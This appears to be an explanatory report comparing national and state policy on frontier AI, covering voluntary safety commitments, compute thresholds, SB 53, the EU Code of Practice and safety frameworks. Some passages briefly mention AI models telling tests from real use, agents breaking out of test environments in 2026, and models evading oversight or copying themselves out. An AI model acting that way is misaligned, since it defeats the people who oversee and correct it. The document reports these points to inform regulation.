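# Safety reporting, AI regulators and public-sector AI leadership in national policy on frontier AI

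## Frontier AI, voluntary safety promises and three policy responses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models can write text and code, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems usually did one job. Developers train them by having computers process huge quantities of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a good deal of safety policy concerns theft.

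Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed on a definition of frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, includes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold rises as the technology improves, so the leading models of 2023 would not qualify today. Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold usually base it on the amount of computation used in training.

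Very few companies can afford to build a frontier AI model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The best-known developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. China has several, including Zhipu AI, and France has Mistral AI. The companies that most governments want to govern are therefore based in other countries.

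Frontier policies concern three severe harms. The first is help with weapons. A model that knows enough biology or chemistry might guide a novice through steps that used to need an expert. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. The second is cyberattack, where the evidence is more concrete. In one competition, an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model uncovered thousands of new ones. Ritchie recounts in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the British Chancellor then told banks to prepare for a major security event. The third is loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Much of the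 evidence for this comes from experiments, but models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it once was.

### What developers know and governments do not

Developers test their models before release and often during training. They learn how far a model can help with a dangerous request, how often its safeguards fail and what went wrong during development. Outsiders learn little of this unless developers tell them. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of it, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping the model secure. But outsiders cannot get the missing information by repeating the work, because that would cost about as much as the model did.

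Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, and it gives outside researchers nothing to examine. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a legal obstacle to that oversight. A regulator can demand information only from a company that the law covers, and coverage depends on facts such as how much computation the company used in training and what the model can do. If the model has been used only internally, only the company has those facts, and the regulator cannot compel it to hand them over until someone has shown that the law applies.

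*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study for the state's policymakers, uses tobacco as an example of what can go wrong when the company selling a product also holds the best evidence on its risks. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they paid for statements that stressed uncertainty. The full record came out through litigation, which ended in a settlement in 1998, more than forty years after the first strong studies. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same motives, and it notes that many of them have asked for transparency. It adds that disclosure alone would not have been enough, since a company can also distort public understanding of evidence that is already available, so someone independent has to check.

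Another difficulty is that developers do not fully know the risks themselves. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests do not establish that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have appeared. Developers can report to government only what they have managed to find out, so compulsory reporting would give the state more of what companies know but do little to reduce the scientific uncertainty.

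### From Bletchley to Seoul

Voluntary reporting began in Washington in July 2023, a few months before Bletchley, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. Other companies joined later. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), one commitment was to publish a report with every major public release that went beyond the state of the art. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a standing document on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its models.

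At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier developers bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" on their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but set no deadline and did not define what a developer had to publish. A smaller group of governments, without China, met ten or so leading companies on the second day. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing.

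The next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, produced much more detailed promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If no safeguard could do so, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each was to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In those cases they would share more with governments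 "as appropriate". The text does not name an inspector or set a penalty for breaking the commitments.

### Why the promises came to look weak

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise to publish a framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the breakdown in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve companies published frameworks, although no law required them to.

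*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks published by the twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. That is a hard standard for such a young industry, but it does not fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%. A common fault was wording such as "may consider", which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word.

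The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what the company's voluntary safety promises required. Google released the model in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and tests. It published a six-page version three weeks later and a longer one in late June. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter calling the delay a breach of trust, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Google answered that it was meeting its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model. It had labelled the March version a "preview", but the parliamentarians wanted "deployment" to mean the moment the public gets access. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company's reading was absurd, but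 each decided for itself what its promise covered.

The White House had set up no means of checking whether companies kept their eight voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on those commitments, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. But a company with excellent security would also score zero if it had published nothing about it, and only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies broke them.

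Anthropic's case is perhaps the most telling, because the company explained its decision. Its original framework implied that it would pause development if it could not make a model acceptably safe, a commitment it dropped in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, describe the reasoning as a collective action problem in which a company that stops while its rivals carry on falls behind, and less careful companies take the lead. They point out that the old pledge already had an escape clause in a footnote, and they came to think that candour was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Semafor noted in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no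 single company can slow down without regulatory input. If they are right, better drafting would not have saved the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, because a company that kept it would accept a disadvantage that its competitors could avoid.

Some governments had expected to need law from the start. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which the UK's Conservative government published three months before the Seoul summit, defended voluntary measures as right for the moment but said that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required" in every country. It argued that rules made before anyone understood the risks might forfeit benefits and be poorly suited to later dangers. Labour's manifesto that summer promised binding rules for the most powerful models and an office to speed up regulators. California (through SB 53), New York and the European Union have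 since turned parts of the voluntary system into legal duties. These laws require kinds of documents that companies had already developed under that system.

### Three instruments for three different gaps

Safety reporting addresses the lack of information. It takes several forms, which have different triggers. A safety framework covers all of a company's models and changes only when the company revises it. Anthropic's framework, for example, tied stricter safeguards to a given level of skill in biology, and the company activated those safeguards in May 2025. A model report, usually called a system card or model card, covers one model and appears at or before release. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI warned that the models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. An incident report notifies government that a model has caused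 serious harm, escaped its limits or been stolen, or that one of these nearly happened. SB 53 set up a channel for such notices, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A government would want to hear about events like the 2026 cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

Information does not by itself let a government act. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI but cannot make or enforce rules. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, was able to examine the dangerous capabilities of Mythos, but it could not have insisted on doing so. Ritchie, who wants a separate regulator for frontier models, stresses that it also could not have ordered Anthropic to change anything. Anthropic's executives chose which businesses got early access to the model, and British ministers had no formal say. A dedicated AI regulator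 is meant to supply this authority. Its main task is to make or enforce rules on AI, and it has legal powers over companies. These might include demanding test results, imposing fines or, in the strongest designs, holding back a release.

A regulatory innovation office helps existing regulators to approve and adapt to new technology faster. It does not regulate companies itself, though it is easy to confuse with a regulator in a party manifesto. For example, a company with an AI tool that reads medical scans may need answers from a medical regulator and a data protection authority, neither of which has seen anything like the product before. Britain tried a similar approach in 2024 with the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot in which four regulators, including those for data protection and financial services, offered innovators a shared advice service.

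The frontier regulator exists to put duties on a few very large developers, and the innovation office to shorten the wait for many firms. The office succeeds when products reach the market sooner, while the regulator may do its job best by delaying one. A single organisation with both tasks would face that conflict whenever a powerful company complained of slow treatment. The two aims partly overlap, because clear standards can give customers confidence and spare companies guesswork, as they have for over-the-counter medicines. But setting up an innovation office gives a government no power over frontier developers, and a frontier regulator will not help the firm with the medical scanner.

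The remaining instrument, public-sector AI leadership, concerns the government's own capacity to deal with AI. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation takes years, and that some institutions struggle to build enough technical skill to engage with AI research. A safety report is of little use to a ministry if nobody there can judge whether its tests were any good. Governments have responded by appointing ministers for AI, advisers to the head of government, and chief AI officers, who are responsible for how a ministry or agency uses AI. These jobs differ more than their titles suggest. A minister may steer a bill on frontier developers through parliament, while a chief AI officer mostly deals with the software that the department buys and runs, and may never read a frontier developer's safety report.

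## Which developers and models have to report

Safety reporting laws apply to a few of the thousands of companies that build products with AI, and each company needs to know in advance whether it is covered. Lawmakers have used four tests to decide: training compute, revenue, spending on AI development, and designation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Revenue and spending measure the size of the developer. Designation means that an authority decides the law covers a particular model because of its abilities or impact, even if it falls short on compute.

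All the laws compared here use compute in deciding which developers and models have to report. Developers know how much compute a model will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips, but nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do until it exists. In *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

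| Law | Training compute (operations) | Company test for heavier duties | Who can change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Legislature |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Legislature |
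| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | None | Government, by decree |
| US FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Over 10^26 | Large: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

The EU's AI Act formally bases its safety duties on capability, applying them to models with "high impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. A developer can contest this by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on safeguards it has added, and the duties apply while the Commission considers its challenge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert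 from its scientific panel. The criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. Models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The three state laws share nearly identical definitions. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The same figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set that threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

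The bill that New York's legislature first passed covered companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, as the National Law Review explained at the time. The final version uses California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois adopted both of California's figures in a law that its governor signed in July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives January 2027 as the law's starting date, though many of its duties begin in 2028. New York's law takes effect the same month as Illinois's.

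The FRONTIER Act would make spending a criterion again. The bill was still in committee in the US House in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three tiers. Any developer that exceeds 10^26 operations falls into the lowest tier, whatever its income. The two higher tiers combine revenue with AI spending over the previous 36 months. The U.S. House of Representatives' text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts money for development, training, security and evaluation as spending, however the company accounts for it. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which adds criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is.

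### Estimating a model's compute

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are its weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. That gives the usual estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those the calculation counts only the active parameters.

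Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds every compute threshold in the table.

Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100, a common chip, training the trillion-parameter model would take 50,000 H100s about 84 days.

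Developers do this calculation themselves. The EU allows an error of up to 30%, which is too small to move either model across a threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25, which can happen before training is complete. Outsiders can check the calculation only if they know the number of parameters and training tokens, or the hardware used.

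### One developer under each law

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model sells access to it in all these places. The developer had $200 million in revenue last year and has spent $3 billion on AI development over three years, most of it investors' money.

In the EU, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and keep the technical documentation and copyright policy that other general-purpose models also need. These duties apply whatever the developer's revenue. Revenue is also irrelevant in South Korea, provided that the model meets the decree's other criteria.

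In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer that is not classed as large must publish a short report on its model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments or tell the state about risks from internal deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit, but only of large developers.

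In two of the states, even the light duties are weakly enforceable, because the civil penalty clauses cover only large developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the clause in SB 53, which applies to a "large frontier developer" that fails to report an incident or makes a false statement. The equivalent clause in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same limit. If the developer in the example concealed an incident, it would break both laws without being liable for either civil penalty.

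The developer would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act because it passes both the $50 million and the $1 billion thresholds. It would have to publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department, undergo an annual audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It would fall well short of the top tier, where developers must also retain a licensed verifier.

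If the company had trained only the 400-billion-parameter model, the EU's rules would apply to it in full, but none of the American rules would, even with $10 billion in revenue.

### Rules for models and rules for companies

Lawmakers who attach duties to models reason that the danger comes from what a model can do. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous if its developer has no customers. But because developers constantly update, merge and compress their models, regulators then have to decide what counts as one model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the trillion-parameter model, that would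 be 6 × 10^25 operations, and the Commission expects few modifications to be that large for now.

Much of a safety framework describes the company's security, internal reporting lines and procedure for approving a release, which are much the same whichever model it is working on. A size test also spares small firms the cost of maintaining such documents. In statements on Capitol Releases, supporters of the FRONTIER Act defend it by arguing that developers should not all face the same rules. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good reason to exempt small companies with ordinary models, but it does not apply to small companies with frontier models.

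The American laws use compute to decide which developers they cover and company size to decide how much each must do. This is a reasonable design because it can tie the model report to the model and the framework to the company. But revenue is a weak measure of size, since a company's sales last year reveal little about the model it is training now, especially if investors are funding it. Spending is a better measure because it pays for the chips and staff. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to leave the lowest tier, so a company with $3 billion in spending and no product would stay there. Removing the revenue condition from the middle tier would fix this.

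### How a capable model could escape

The simple formula covers only the main training run, and critics worry about later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. But all three states' laws include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes in the total. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could therefore cross the American line by using another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on it, nearly twice the compute of the original run. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but leaves out testing and failed experiments.

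A more serious gap is that a model's training total excludes the compute used to run it. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. The Commission could designate such a model because of what it can do, but the state laws contain no comparable power.

Distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on a larger one's outputs, also weakens the link between compute and capability. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. If the larger model had a trillion parameters and generated 1 trillion of those tokens, that would add about 2 × 10^24 operations and put the student over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25. New York's 2025 bill covered models distilled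 from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The amended law has no such clause, so a student nearly as capable as the larger model could need no transparency report of its own.

More efficient training has a similar effect across the whole industry. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. Meanwhile, bigger data centres push more models over any fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will no longer be at the frontier.

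The laws cover foreign developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but are hard to enforce against them. The EU rules apply to any company that makes a model available in Europe, wherever the company is based, and the exemptions for open-source models end once a model counts as a systemic risk. If a foreign developer explicitly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a European product may take on the developer's duties. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. But a developer with no office or assets there has little to lose by ignoring a fine, and no authority can recall weights that people have already copied.

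### Updating the thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that officials can update the numbers by rule, which is true in the EU but much less so in America. The European Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks without a new act of parliament, although the text in force in July 2026 still had the original 10^25. California's legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definitions. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them. Officials will also send recommendations to the legislatures in New York from 2028 and in Illinois from 2029. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the choice of companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years.

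Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for staying flexible as AI changes. The bill is flexible mainly about how developers manage risk. It would let the Commerce Department raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would exempt companies whose models had fallen behind, but it would not bring in a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Lowering them enough to cover that model would also cover many harmless ones. An authority that could designate models by capability would avoid this trade-off, but it would need tests good enough to find the dangerous model.

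## What safety reports contain and how much they reveal

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. To see what the law requires, suppose a large developer trains a new frontier model, lets its own staff use it for four months, and then sells access to the public.

### One model under SB 53

The developer must have a safety framework on its website from the start of training. The framework applies to all the developer's frontier models and must cover ten topics. The developer has to explain which capabilities would be dangerous enough to count as a threshold, what safeguards follow when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, makes sure staff follow the framework, revises the framework, and draws on national and international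 standards. Finally, it must explain how it reviews test results before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

All this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Information available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. On a plain reading, a cyberattack in which a human criminal directs the model throughout does not count either.

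SB 53 requires a developer to publish a model report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to others for use. The developer does not have to publish anything when the training run ends. Sharing the model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

During the four months of internal use, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule, so the office might receive one summary before the public gets the model. Only staff who need to know may read the summaries, and California's public records law does not apply to them. The office will report to the legislature on incidents every year, but the law does not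 require it to include anything from these summaries.

The developer must publish a model report (a "transparency report" in SB 53) at or before a model's release. Seven of the required items are simple facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that includes all this information meets the requirement.

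The law does not require the developer to run any particular test or report scores. A developer could arguably satisfy the statute by writing that it had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, that an outside firm had taken part, and that the model stayed below the company's threshold. A specialist would still want to know how many tasks the model attempted, how well it did, and whether the testers had switched off its safeguards to see what it could do without them.

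The developer may also redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But SB 53 does not require it to send that version to the state, so an official who doubted a redaction would need some other legal power to see the removed material.

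A large developer's most demanding duty is to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it must publish, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not. If the framework commits the company to having outside evaluators examine every new model, releasing one without them is a violation, but not if the wording is only that the company "may" use them. The developer can also change a commitment before releasing a model. Nobody has to approve the change, and the developer has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new text with a justification. The framework also sets out when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the developer has some say over when it must report.

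### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives little detail on how developers should meet its safety duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

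Signing the safety chapter is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it, and Meta did not. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act, and Kodama and Chen point to Commission guidance that such companies may receive more requests for information and access to their models. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

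As in California, a signatory to the EU code writes a framework for all its models and a report on each one. But it sends them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The model report must arrive before the model goes on the market and describe how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP.

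The larger difference is that the Code specifies how developers should do much of the work. Kodama and Chen report that, under the Code, evaluators should have adequate staff, computing power and information about the model, with at least twenty business days of access recommended before release. As far as security allows, they may also need access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and a version with minimal safeguards. The developer must bring in independent evaluators as well as its own, unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's definition. Its security must at least be able to stop criminals, disloyal staff and a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Before going ahead, the developer must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance.

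The Code's list of risks is also broader. It adds harmful manipulation, and its cyber offence category includes human attackers who use a model as an assistant. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But much will depend on what the AI Office decides words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" require.

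### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's amended RAISE Act repeats SB 53's ten topics almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). However, it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Under the New York act, a developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, and state officials may pass the summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly lets Californian officials forward incident reports and whistleblower reports, but it does not mention forwarding the summaries.

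The New York regulator will have broad power to make rules, which California's does not, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This power could matter more than any difference in the wording of the two laws, because the regulator could specify what "in detail" means.

New York also dropped provisions when it amended the version of the law that the governor had signed in December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That version would have prohibited the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required an annual outside audit, and protected employees who reported safety concerns. An early text of the bill from the New York State Senate, unlike the amended law, would have made developers write their compliance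 requirements precisely enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

Illinois follows California on what reports must contain and adds two requirements that make them easier to check. Developers must provide the summaries in their model reports in a machine-readable format, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the state does not automatically see them. The developer makes the permitted redactions to the audit report before sending it to the Attorney General and the emergency agency, as DLA Piper (2026) explains.

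| | California | EU Code | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Sent to the AI Office | Published, "in detail" | Published, from 2028 |
| Model report | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office before the model goes on the market | Published by release | Published by release, with machine-readable summaries |
| Outside evaluators | Developer describes its own approach | Required, with an exception for similarly safe models | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach |
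| Change to the framework | New text and a justification within 30 days | Update and changelog to the AI Office within five business days | New text and a justification within 30 days | New text and a justification within 30 days |

### Who reads the reports

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study behind SB 53, favoured publication, saying that "public-facing transparency requirements" would "best advance accountability" (quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). A published report can reach researchers, investors, customers and rival companies as well as officials, any of whom may spot a problem that a small government office missed. Stelling and colleagues add that once one company publicly commits to a safeguard, its competitors find it harder to call the safeguard impractical.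 Their study compares frameworks, which outsiders could not do if the documents were held only in a regulator's files.

The argument for keeping safety reports confidential is that the best ones would contain information attackers could use. A full account of a model's safeguards would include the attacks that got past them, and a full account of the company's security would help a thief. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that incident reports and assessments of internal use might contain information that could threaten public safety. Developers may also be franker with an official than with the press, though only if the official can understand the report and is prepared to act on it.

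A government can get some public disclosure and some detail by asking for a short public version of a safety report and a full one for officials. The EU Code comes close to this, since the AI Office receives the detailed reports and signatories publish summaries where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. California's arrangement is harder to defend. The public gets a summary of the assessments made for release, and the state gets a summary of the assessments of internal use, so neither routinely receives the underlying evidence. Confidential reports ought to be more detailed, because a developer has little reason to send only a summary if a few officials will guard the document closely.

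### Disclosure rules and safety rules

A duty to disclose a risk does not require a developer to limit it. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to ensure safety. A developer could truthfully report that its model gives serious help with a biological weapon, that its safeguards are weak, and that it is releasing the model anyway, and it would still comply with SB 53 as long as its framework allowed the release. The clause that New York deleted could have made such a release illegal.

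Disclosure works best when the person who reads the warning is the person at risk, as when someone with a nut allergy checks a food label. Most victims of an engineered disease would never have used the model that helped create it or heard of its system card, and customers who read the card might still want the product. Market pressure is therefore likely to be weak against this kind of harm, which is a good argument for a rule that limits the risk directly.

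Legal safety standards are hard to write. A phrase like "unreasonable risk" leaves a court to decide what was reasonable, probably after the damage is done. A precise standard avoids that problem but goes out of date. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so a law that had set its limit at those tests would by now have blocked the models or needed rewriting. Illinois's legislators faced the same problem. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the Illinois law but accepts that safety benchmarks "remain contested and elusive". It notes that the state's audit will check whether a developer followed its own framework, but will not judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

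The EU takes a middle course. The AI Act requires developers to reduce severe risks, and the Code prescribes steps for doing so, but each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision, while California's officials can only hold a developer to what it wrote.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A rule that developers must follow their own frameworks is only as strong as those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and supported each of their 780 judgements with quotations and reasons. The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

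The results by area are more useful than the totals. On governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, the median company scored 20%, but one that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Companies could borrow governance arrangements from banks or airlines, so these low scores are hard to excuse. On analysing and evaluating risk, the same combination of best scores reached only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this well.

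Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Typical frameworks refer to "severe" or "acceptable" risk without measurable conditions, which makes them easy for developers to comply with. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already thought of. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a means for outsiders to hold them to account. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less than that.

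Outsiders can help hold a company to even a weak commitment if they notice when it changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether they could notice. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of the same twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, he asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

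Eight of the revisions came with a company account of what had changed. Those revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not identify 252 of them (64%). This is a strict measure, because in 134 of those cases the company had given some indication, such as naming the type of commitment that had changed. In the other 118 cases (30% of all the changes), it had given none. For instance, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating" AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", and the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

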